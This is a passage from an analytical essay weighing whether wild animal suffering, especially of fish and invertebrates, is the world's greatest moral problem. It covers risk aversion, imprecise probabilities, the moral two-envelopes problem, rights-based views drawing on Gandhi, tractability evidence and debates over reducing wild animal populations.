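People often turn down a bet that is good on average. Clatterbuck's example is a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails. Its expected value is $50, but a cautious person may refuse it. One theory of such caution, from the philosopher Lara Buchak, starts with the worst outcome and gives less weight to the chance of doing better. If the person squares that chance, the toss is worth

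−100 + 0.5² × 300 = −$25

With shrimp, this kind of caution favours animals, because the worst outcome is that they are sentient and suffering in huge numbers. The 90% chance that they feel nothing counts as only 81%, so the 10% chance that they are sentient counts as 19%.

Someone else may fear wasting their effort. Clatterbuck imagines Jane, a major donor who moves millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to helping farmed insects, because insects have a 1% chance of being sentient. She is 99% sure that her money will achieve nothing. A simple way to express this fear is to square the probability that a project makes a difference. The shrimp project's 10% then counts as 1%, while the project for people keeps its full value.

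| What the donor cares about | Value of helping shrimp | Value of helping people | Probability of sentience at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| Avoiding the worst outcome | 190,000 | 40,000 | 2% |
| Avoiding wasted effort | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20% |

Chickens, which are both numerous and very probably sentient, beat shrimp and people under all three attitudes in Clatterbuck's own comparison.

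The fear of wasted effort reverses the choice between shrimp and people because the shrimp project is only 25 times as good even if shrimp are sentient. In the insect example, the ratio is 25 million. Squaring the 1% probability of sentience gives 0.01%, which still leaves insects with 2,500 times the human total. A donor's fear of wasted effort is also a reason to choose one project over another, but it doesn't reduce the insects' suffering.

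In the comments on Fischer's essay, Michael St Jules pointed out that almost any effort to help farmed animals changes how much land people use, which might hurt enormous numbers of wild invertebrates. Anyone who weighs harms more heavily than benefits might therefore prefer to do nothing. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions of the theory meant to improve on this, but some of them could favour bets on invertebrates even more strongly than plain expected value does.

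A third attitude is a dislike of acting on probabilities that nobody really knows. Clatterbuck says it favours either helping animals whose sentience is more certain or funding more research on invertebrates. According to *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, it can also be a good reason to divide money among several charities.

### Using a range instead of one number

Anthony DiGiovanni would use imprecise probabilities to capture the suspicion that the sorcerer is lying. You might say that insects have between a 1% and a 50% chance of sentience, rather than exactly 30%, and that the evidence doesn't favour any number in that range over another. On a common version of this approach, one total is larger than another only if it is larger at every probability in the range.

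If intensity is proportional to neuron count and severity is the same for all groups, a group's expected suffering would equal humanity's at a probability of sentience of about 7% for wild fish, 3% for ants and termites, and 0.5% for nematodes.

If the probability that fish are sentient is between 10% and 80%, their expected suffering exceeds that of people throughout the range. For ants, the critical probability, above which their expected suffering exceeds that of people, is 3%. A range of 1% to 50% includes values on both sides of it, so the comparison has no answer. The same is true for nematodes with a range of zero to 7%. Using trait scores lowers the critical probability to about one in 67,000 for fish, and lower still for ants and nematodes. The expected suffering of fish and ants would then exceed that of people throughout their ranges, but that of nematodes still wouldn't, because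 their range includes zero. The claim that fish suffer more than people is therefore better supported under imprecise probabilities than the same claim about the smallest animals.

### Weighing several models

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in 2011 that we shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, even when they have no bias. A rough calculation that gives a gigantic answer is more likely to be wrong than one that gives a modest answer, so it should move us less. In the simplest mathematical version, you start from a prior guess of zero with uncertainty *S*, and a new calculation gives an answer *X* with error *E*. Your revised estimate is

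*X* × *S*² ÷ (*S*² + *E*²)

In the insect example, *X* is 250,000 times humanity's total suffering, with an error just as large. If your prior uncertainty is only as large as humanity's total, the revised estimate is four millionths of that total, and human suffering ranks first. If your prior uncertainty is also 250,000 times the human total, the revised estimate is 125,000 times that total, and insect suffering ranks first.

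Grilo accepts the method but disputes the prior. In *Debate* he argues that a confident prior makes sense only for effects on people, and that any reasonable prior about soil animals must be very uncertain. He is right that the prior decides the outcome, since no calculation can persuade someone who starts out nearly sure that insects don't matter. That near-certainty is hard to defend now that bees and flies have passed several tests for pain.

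Karnofsky has also proposed judging an action by several models at once, so that the result doesn't depend on any single model. One of his criteria is whether the action departs greatly from normal behaviour. Crisford asked whether this criterion just formalises the feeling that an action is absurd. DiGiovanni is also sceptical of it, and adds that Karnofsky still relies on precise numbers. If several of the models consider only people, this approach can keep humans ranked first, but the ranking then depends mostly on the choice of models.

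### Birch's rule of proportionate precaution

Birch starts from a duty that he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, instead of multiplying by the probability of sentience. In his view, if the evidence makes an animal's sentience a realistic possibility, anyone whose decisions put it at risk must consider precautions, and these must be proportionate. He told 80,000 Hours that it isn't enough to say we should err on the side of caution, because that could mean anything from a tiny gesture to a dramatic change in how we live.

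Birch considers a precaution proportionate if it is morally permissible in principle, reduces the risk to an acceptable level (or as far as any permissible option can), imposes no more burden than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how we treat similar cases. Under his proposal, experts judge the evidence about sentience, and panels of ordinary citizens judge whether a precaution is proportionate.

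Birch thinks adult insects qualify for precautions, but he lists insect larvae, spiders and nematodes as priorities for investigation because the evidence about them is too thin to guide any precaution. His procedure does not multiply a guessed 1% chance of sentience by 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes.

But his rule produces no ranking. It can give a government reason to consider stunning crabs before boiling them, but it can't show whether crabs or people suffer more in total. It also concerns risks that human activities create, so a fish larva that starves at sea falls largely outside it. This makes the rule much more useful for regulating a shrimp farm than for working out what the worst thing in the world is.

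### The two-envelopes problem

Even someone willing to multiply by probabilities faces a puzzle about which species to use as the standard of comparison. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an insect's pain is a tenth as intense as a person's, and a 50% chance that it is a billionth as intense. If there are 10¹⁸ insects, there are 125 million for each person.

| Held fixed | If a tenth is right | If a billionth is right | Average |
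|---|---|---|---|
| Human pain = 1 | An insect's pain is 0.1 | An insect's pain is 0.000000001 | An insect's pain is 0.05 |
| Insect pain = 1 | A person's pain is 10 | A person's pain is 1 billion | A person's pain is about 500 million |

There are 125 million insects per person. If the value of human pain is held fixed, those insects count for as much as about 6 million people. If the value of insect pain is held fixed, one person counts for as much as 500 million insects, four times the number per person. The same beliefs can therefore put insects first by a factor of millions or people first by a factor of four, depending on which value is held fixed.

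The puzzle is named after a game with two envelopes, one holding twice as much money as the other. You pick one, and the other seems equally likely to hold half as much or double, which would make it worth 1.25 times yours on average. This suggests you should switch, and then, by the same reasoning, switch back. Shiller's *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (2024) explains one common diagnosis by putting $10 in one envelope and $20 in the other. Switching gains $10 if you hold the smaller amount and loses $10 if you hold the larger, so it gains nothing on average. On this diagnosis, the mistake is using "the amount in my envelope" as a unit when that amount could be either $10 or $20.

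Averages of ratios mislead in general. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* describes two charities, each of which independently has an even chance of doing 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar. The ratio of the second charity's value to the first's averages about 250, and so does the ratio of the first's to the second's, although both charities have the same odds.

Shiller proposes holding the value of human suffering fixed when comparing species. We know from experience how bad a migraine is, and learning how much chickens suffer wouldn't change that. We are uncertain how the animal's pain compares, so the animal's value should be the one that varies. Using "one insect's pain" as the unit is like counting in terms of the money in the unopened envelope, since it could be either of two very different amounts. Michael St Jules, who began as a sceptic about such comparisons, reaches the same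 conclusion in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*. He adds that an insect may feel nothing, and if the unit may be zero, the expected value of a person measured in that unit is infinite or undefined.

Holding the human's moral weight fixed favours animals most, but it has an odd consequence. A commenter in *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, a copy of Shiller's post with its discussion, imagined a human and an alien who both reason this way. Each expects the other's species to matter more than its own. An earlier reply was that they have different evidence, since each knows only its own pain. The commenter then imagined a person who has lost all memory of pain and pleasure and so has no familiar feeling to use as a unit.

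Tomasik thinks the solution depends on the kind of doubt. In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, he accepts ordinary expected values for factual doubts, such as how many neurons an elephant's brain uses for pleasure. If the doubt is about how much to care about a small brain, he thinks there is no common unit for comparing the moral views. Suppose one view values an elephant as much as a person, and another values it a quarter as much. Averaging them evenly makes two elephants worth 1.25 people. Multiplying all of the second view's values by 1,000 changes none of its choices, but it reverses the average ranking, with the person now worth 500.5 and the two elephants 251. Tomasik would rather treat the views as factions in a parliament that bargain over how to divide resources.

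Shiller replies that Rethink Priorities' ranges reflect only factual doubt about how brains and behaviour relate to pleasure and pain, because the ranges all rest on the assumption that pleasure and pain are what matter. That fits a ranking by total suffering, as long as there is a fact about how an ant's pain compares with a person's. Someone who doubts that there is such a fact is in Tomasik's position.

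Karnofsky faced this problem as a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, a foundation. In 2018 he wrote that he preferred to keep the value of a human fixed but had no clear principle for doing so. If chickens had a 50% chance of counting 1% as much as people and a 50% chance of not counting, they would count 0.5% as much on average, and most of the money would go to them. One alternative he described was to split the budget in half, with one half spent on a human-centred view that puts people first and the other on an animal-inclusive view that could put animals first. He called this "blunt and unprincipled", but it would let the foundation avoid choosing a unit.

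## Whether the most suffering is the greatest moral problem

Even if wild animals account for most of the world's suffering, it takes two more premises to call their suffering the greatest moral problem, the one with the strongest claim on our effort. We must have a moral reason to relieve suffering that nobody caused, and we must be able to do something about it. If a star exploded and killed a civilisation in another galaxy, it would be terrible, but nobody here would have a problem to work on. A foundation dividing its budget between people and animals therefore needs to know more than how much each group suffers.

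### Suffering that nobody causes

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, accept the first premise almost automatically. Sebo writes in *Wild animal ethics* that for them, reducing wild animal suffering should be a top priority, all else equal, whether or not people are responsible for it. He says wild animals experience more than 99% of suffering but get less than 1% of social support. Measured by trait scores, their share of suffering is even higher than 99% when fish are included. Measured by neuron counts, it is about 87% if fish are the smallest animals included, and about 95% if arthropods and nematodes are included too.

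Moen also wants to persuade people who aren't consequentialists. He starts with Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by can save if they are willing to get their clothes wet. Most people think the passer-by must save the child, and that it makes little difference whether the child slipped or was pushed. Moen then replaces the child with a puppy. The reason to help may be weaker, but he sees no way to remove it entirely without holding that species matters in itself. Sittler-Adamczewski gives a similar case with a wild animal. You are walking away from a forest fire with a rifle and pass a fawn that has a broken leg and will burn alive unless you shoot it.

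Both cases support a duty to help when helping takes little sacrifice and is certain to work. They don't show that this duty is as strong as the duty not to cause suffering, or that it applies when someone can't tell whether helping will do harm.

Tom Regan, a philosopher who argued that animals have rights, rejected even the weaker claim for wildlife managers. He wrote that managers should let animals be and allow these "other nations" to carve out their own destiny. Moen replies that a tiger is as external to a gazelle as a human is, and asks why Regan treats gazelles as radical libertarians. The comparison with nations also gives Regan little support, since few people think that respect for a foreign country rules out famine relief.

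### Harm we do and harm we fail to prevent

Many people who accept a duty to help still think the duty not to harm is stronger. Sebo illustrates their view with a pond. You may not have to rescue everyone who falls in, but if you push somebody in, even by accident, you have to get them out. On this kind of rights view, farmed animals have a stronger claim than wild ones, because people breed and confine them and could stop. In Birch's summary, the philosopher Clare Palmer holds that we have a duty not to harm any sentient animal, but a duty to help only those our own actions have exposed to hardship.

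For farmed animals to come first, suffering we cause would have to weigh about 5 times as much as suffering we don't, if only mammals and birds count and we compare species by trait scores. With fish included, it would have to weigh about 6,700 times as much by trait scores, or about 230 times by neuron counts. A rights theorist would object to using a multiplier, because most rights views treat the duty not to harm as a limit on what we may do, however much suffering we could prevent by breaking it, at least until the stakes become extreme.

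The line between caused and natural harm is also hard to draw. Sebo points out that people kill trillions of wild animals a year through deforestation, fishing and farming, and that climate change adds fires, floods and hunger. Under Palmer's view, as Birch reads it, even wild insects therefore have a claim to help. Johannsen goes further, arguing that human activity constantly changes which animals are born, and that if this creates a duty to make amends, we owe wild animals protection or compensation for many of the harms they suffer, including predation.

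All the suffering of farmed animals equals only 0.015% of the suffering of wild vertebrates when measured by trait scores, or about 0.4% when measured by neuron counts. So if people are responsible for more than that small share of wild vertebrate suffering, wild animals could come first even for someone who counts only the harm that people do. But nobody knows what share people are responsible for, and human activity may also prevent suffering by leaving fewer wild animals alive.

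### A duty to help within limits

In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, Johannsen argues for helping wild animals from a moderate version of the rights view, on which rights limit what we may do but can be overridden when enough is at stake. He relies on the r-selection argument, and says the fact that most sentient animals die young and painfully is enough for "a cautious commitment to large-scale intervention". He doesn't claim here that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature, so the duty he defends holds even if the optimists about the net balance are right.

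Palmer has reminded Johannsen of reasons for restraint, chiefly that people tend to overrate their own knowledge and have often treated nature oppressively. Johannsen accepts both as reasons to leave nature alone for now, but thinks they will no longer apply once people know enough to intervene carefully and for the animals' benefit.

Johannsen's preferred method is a gene drive, a technique that spreads an engineered trait through a wild population. The trait would act as a painkiller for the first few weeks of life. Pain has a sensory side, which tells the animal that something is wrong, and an emotional side, which makes the animal mind. Johannsen would dull only the emotional side, and he notes that researchers have already produced mice that suffer less. He expects the young to die at the same rate as before, with little effect on predators or the wider ecosystem. This is doubtful for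 hunger, because a fish larva that doesn't mind being hungry may not search for food. If fewer larvae survived, predators and the wider ecosystem would be affected.

### Insects and Gandhi's hermit

Rights views face a problem if insects are sentient. Birch (2026), in *Ethics for a large sentient world*, wants to hold that every sentient being has a right not to be harmed without good justification, but ordinary farming and malaria control would then violate that right on an enormous scale. One new insecticide for bed nets cramps mosquitoes' wing muscles, so they can't fly and they starve. Without treated nets, though, more children would die. Birch argues that self-defence doesn't excuse the killing, because each mosquito or aphid poses a negligible threat.

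Birch looks for a solution in essays that Gandhi wrote in 1926. A mill owner had asked whether he could kill about 60 stray dogs, some of them rabid, and Gandhi had said yes, which dismayed other believers in *ahimsa*, or nonviolence towards living beings. Gandhi held that people may harm others to sustain themselves or to protect those in their care, provided that the harm is unavoidable and as small as possible. He also allowed killing for the sake of the animal killed. An abattoir owner might claim a duty to his employees, so Birch adds that a social role creates real duties of care only if someone sincerely committed to nonviolence could take it on.

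In Gandhi's ethics as Birch develops it, "numbers have no role", which Birch calls striking. You may kill a million insects if you must do so to protect your child. The largest total of suffering is therefore not necessarily the greatest moral problem. On this view, it is wrong to farm animals for food that people don't need, and agriculture must undergo sweeping changes, but nobody has a duty towards a fish larva that starves at sea.

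Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, objects that the same rule would let her kill a million children to save her own. She prefers to say that rights can conflict. In her view, protecting human health may sometimes justify overriding an insect's rights, but we still wrong the insect, so we have to keep looking for harmless alternatives.

O'Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, argues that natural suffering would continue even if everyone lived like Gandhi's ideal hermit, who eats fruit and nuts in the forest and harms nothing. Insects would still suffer and die "in their quintillions". O'Brien also thinks that duties of care don't carry over from individuals to large institutions. A woman who grows food for her family may spray her crops, because the family is in her care. But the farms most likely to spare insects altogether, such as sealed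 indoor ones, need governments and large companies that have no personal tie to the people they feed. He suggests treating humanity as a single agent with a duty of care to all sentient beings, since no other species could reduce natural harms and ours has long dominated the planet.

Birch (2026) replies in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* that Pepper's case would hardly arise, because conflicts between people almost always have a peaceful solution. He also argues against Pepper's own view, saying that an insect's right means little if many tiny risks, added together, can override it. He agrees with O'Brien that duties of care don't realistically extend beyond people's personal and professional relationships. So Gandhi's framework can't make wild animal suffering anyone's responsibility, while O'Brien's can, but only by assigning it to an agent that has no way of making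 a decision.

### Whether anyone can help

Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), accept that suffering gives us a reason to prevent it wherever it occurs. But they argue that ecosystems are so hard to predict that no one has reason to expect a large intervention to reduce suffering rather than increase it. They raise this objection to two gene-editing proposals. They would change their minds if researchers built models that could forecast the effects on biodiversity, ecosystems and the animals' own well-being. Sebo describes a similar difficulty with rescuing a single animal, which may die a worse death later and, in the meantime, may eat other animals or deprive them of food.

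Defenders of intervention point to past successes. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Five Questions About Wild Animal Suffering* mentions the eradication of rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and their wild relatives, and the removal from some regions of the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. It argues that critics who say people always make things worse forget that most past interventions in nature served economic goals and ignored animal welfare. Moen makes the same reply to Singer, who wrote in 1973 that interfering with wildlife would probably increase animal suffering.

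These campaigns show that people can remove a horrible cause of suffering from a very large area. It is harder to tell whether total suffering fell. After cattle vaccination freed the wildebeest of the Serengeti from rinderpest in the 1960s, the herd grew from about a quarter of a million to more than a million, until lack of food in the dry season stopped its growth. By then hunger had become the main cause of death, which is the outcome Delon and Purves fear. Another difficulty is that the screwworm fly has spread back through Central America into Mexico since 2023, so keeping it out takes constant work.

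A comment on the forum post *Improving wild animal welfare reliably* describes a possible way around the problem of one cause of suffering replacing another. If people remove the worst cause in a population first, then the next worst, whatever replaces each one should be milder. The commenter wanted to see population models before trusting this, and warned that the worst causes may be too rare to be worth the money. The approach also requires knowing which deaths are worst. For example, removing rinderpest helped if dying of hunger is milder than dying of the disease and the extra wildebeest don't cancel the gain.

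Faria (2023) answers in *Tractability* that calling an intervention infeasible only means that we can't carry it out with our present knowledge. Faria adds that even this is only partly true, because several low-impact interventions are already available. One example is vaccinating European foxes against rabies. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) also defends cautious intervention against the objection that nature is too complex.

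Sittler-Adamczewski poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that natural processes undo every attempt to help wild animals. If animals compete so hard for food that saving one starves another, most are barely surviving, which makes it more plausible that their lives are bad. If competition is weaker, some help will last.

The most practical evidence comes from Rethink Priorities' *A Database of Near-Term Interventions for Wild Animals*, published in March 2026. Researchers spent about 20 hours on each idea, including contraceptive bait for city pigeons. Another idea was to use sex pheromones to stop a moth from mating in rice fields, which was associated with 40% to 56% fewer pesticide applications in Indonesia. The report concludes that there is "nothing robust to all worldviews". One researcher worked on a topic for about 25 hours and drastically changed their mind in the last few. Another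 studied blocked culverts, which keep fish from moving along streams, and couldn't tell whether opening them would be good for fish overall, because many of the fish eat one another. The report says it may take decades of work to become confident in a given intervention.

The case for ranking wild animal suffering first depends on how many fish larvae and soil arthropods there are, but the proposals closest to being put into practice mostly concern pigeons, river fish and crop pests. According to Rethink Priorities' *A landscape analysis of wild animal welfare*, even the movement's outreach to academics does not yet focus on the most abundant groups.

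Most people on both sides therefore recommend research. In one online exchange, a critic complained that Wild Animal Initiative had spent several million dollars over four or five years without producing an intervention or a change in policy. The group replied that it was instead trying to build a self-sustaining scientific field, which would find the best interventions later. That is a reasonable plan for a problem this poorly understood, though failure would be hard to recognise for a long time.

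### Farm reform or wild animals first

People who choose between causes often compare them on scale, neglect and tractability (how much a given effort can achieve). Wild animals rank far above humans and farmed animals on scale if fish count. They are also extremely neglected. Wild Animal Initiative set a target budget of $4.1 million for 2026, or one dollar for every 240 million wild vertebrates. Open Philanthropy, once a major funder, is leaving the field. Neglect suggests that the easiest gains are still available, but it also reflects how little work there is to fund. Five organisations working on the problem estimated that together they could use another $3.8 million in 2027.

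Farm reform is much more tractable than reducing wild animal suffering. Researchers can say what a reform changes and whether it helps, such as how many hours of pain a hen avoids by moving from a cage to an aviary. With wild animals, it is uncertain whether an intervention would do more good or harm, and a huge population multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible good.

An invented example shows how the two considerations interact. Suppose the same money could pay for either a farm reform that would certainly remove 1% of farmed-animal suffering or a wild-animal project that would increase or decrease the suffering of wild vertebrates by one part in 100,000. The table gives the expected reduction in suffering as a share of the human total, using the totals that include fish.

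| Project | Chance that it helps | Trait scores | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm reform | 100% | 0.045 | 0.0003 |
| Wild-animal project | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Wild-animal project | 55% | 0.03 | 0.000007 |
| Wild-animal project | 60% | 0.06 | 0.00001 |
| Wild-animal project | 100% | 0.3 | 0.00007 |

If the wild-animal project is as likely to harm as to help, its expected value is zero, however many animals there are. When animals are weighted by trait scores, the project beats the farm reform once its chance of helping passes 57.5%. When they are weighted by neuron counts, it never does unless it can affect a larger share of the suffering. Someone can therefore consistently believe that wild animal suffering is the worst thing in the world and still give all their money to farm reform. A person who thinks we have a stronger duty to address harm we cause has another reason to do so.

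The table also contains the best argument for research on wild animals. By trait scores, raising the chance of success from 50% to 60% would be worth more than the whole reform. Delon and Purves and their critics disagree about whether research can do that, and how soon. Moen adds that even if nothing can be done today, we must not forget the problem. He compares us to a poor peasant living next to a concentration camp, who can't free the prisoners but should keep looking for ways to help and be ready if one escapes.

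Farm reforms also affect wild animals, mostly because meat production uses so much land. In Reducing Suffering's *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik concludes that giving hens bigger cages may be more clearly good for animals than ending factory farming. Bigger cages help hens without greatly changing how much land people farm, whereas ending factory farming would alter the habitat of vast numbers of wild animals, with unknown results.

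### Fewer animals, less suffering

If most wild lives are bad, the surest way to reduce suffering might be to have fewer wild animals. Sittler-Adamczewski applies this reasoning to vegetarians who avoid meat because they think farmed animals would be better off never existing. He argues that a free-range cow probably has a better life than most wild animals, so these vegetarians should also want fewer wild animals. They could support building large parking lots or donate to a lobby for deforestation. They might even eat more meat, because growing animal feed takes land, and fields hold fewer wild animals than forests.

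He says the conclusion would fail only if cutting wild numbers were over a hundred times harder than cutting farmed numbers by the same proportion. Like his estimate of how small a cut would be enough, that margin depends on counting fish, and building parking lots doesn't reduce the number of fish in the sea. If only land animals count, the margin falls to about seven times.

Habitat loss doesn't reliably reduce the number of animals either. Johannsen notes that species that have many young tend to be adaptable, and that some become more common when people break up their habitat. Only changes that greatly reduce plant growth, such as the spread of deserts, reliably lower their numbers.

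Ranking wild animal suffering first also does not by itself justify removing animals, because removing them would reduce total suffering even if their lives were good. To recommend it, one has to believe either that most of the lives it prevents would be bad on balance, which the evidence does not settle, or, as Tomasik does, that no pleasure can make up for unbearable suffering.

A separate objection is to killing animals. Moen tests it by imagining 20 cows in a burning barn. If you do nothing, ten will escape and ten will burn to death. You could instead gas all 20 painlessly. Moen thinks that if a painless death is no tragedy for a cow but burning is, there is a weighty reason to kill them all. He uses the case in a partial defence of his Noah's Ark Suggestion, which is to keep members of every species in large, protected parks and greatly reduce the number of animals elsewhere. People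 could reduce the numbers by sterilising animals instead of killing them, though Sittler-Adamczewski admits that if some deer have fewer fawns, the extra food may let other animals raise more young.

Johannsen rejects habitat destruction because it kills adult animals whose lives are probably worth living. He had said, for illustration, that killing one animal might be justified to save 10 billion. *Two Challenges to Johannsen on Habitat Destruction* (Fischer 2022) disputed his case, and Johannsen now concedes that the right number is certainly lower than 10 billion and that the number of future births is astronomical. For example, destroying the habitat of the fish that leave 100,000 young per pair would prevent about five million early deaths over 100 generations for each adult killed.

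Johannsen answers that killing is justified only if it is necessary, and that genetic painkillers would be a better way to spare the young from suffering. They would also weaken the case for killing afterwards, because the young would then have only mild aches in their short lives. He thinks such a life is the "headache of disvaluable lives", and that no number of headaches justifies a killing. Nobody has yet developed these painkillers for wild animals, so for now his answer is a better reason to delay habitat destruction than to rule it out permanently.

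The 2026 forum debate about how much ordinary life would make up for excruciating pain began with *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives*, a post by a member called Hans. He objected that nobody has the data to show that wild invertebrates' lives are bad, that killing healthy individuals does not normally help them, and that extinction can't be undone. He also feared that industries that destroy habitats would welcome the idea. He was alarmed by an entry in the Rethink Priorities database on biofuel subsidies as a way to reduce invertebrate numbers, although its authors had concluded that their community was not well placed to act on it.

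Another member replied that Fischer, who helped write the database, generally opposes reducing the number of wild arthropods because it is so uncertain whether their lives are good or bad. This member also doubted that anyone could tell whether the subsidies would raise or lower arthropod numbers. A third said that the opposite belief is dangerous too, since people who wrongly think insects' lives are good could do tremendous harm by increasing insect numbers.

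Hans wanted to be certain that the animals' lives were bad before anyone reduced their numbers. His main opponent asked what he would say if there were a 99% chance that the lives were bad and a 1% chance that they were equally good. Certainty is too strict a standard, because people make grave decisions for children and pets without it. But the opponent put the chance that the lives were bad at about 50%. At those odds, the expected gain from removing the animals is zero, so waiting loses nothing in expectation. Unlike destroying a forest, waiting also lets people change their minds later.
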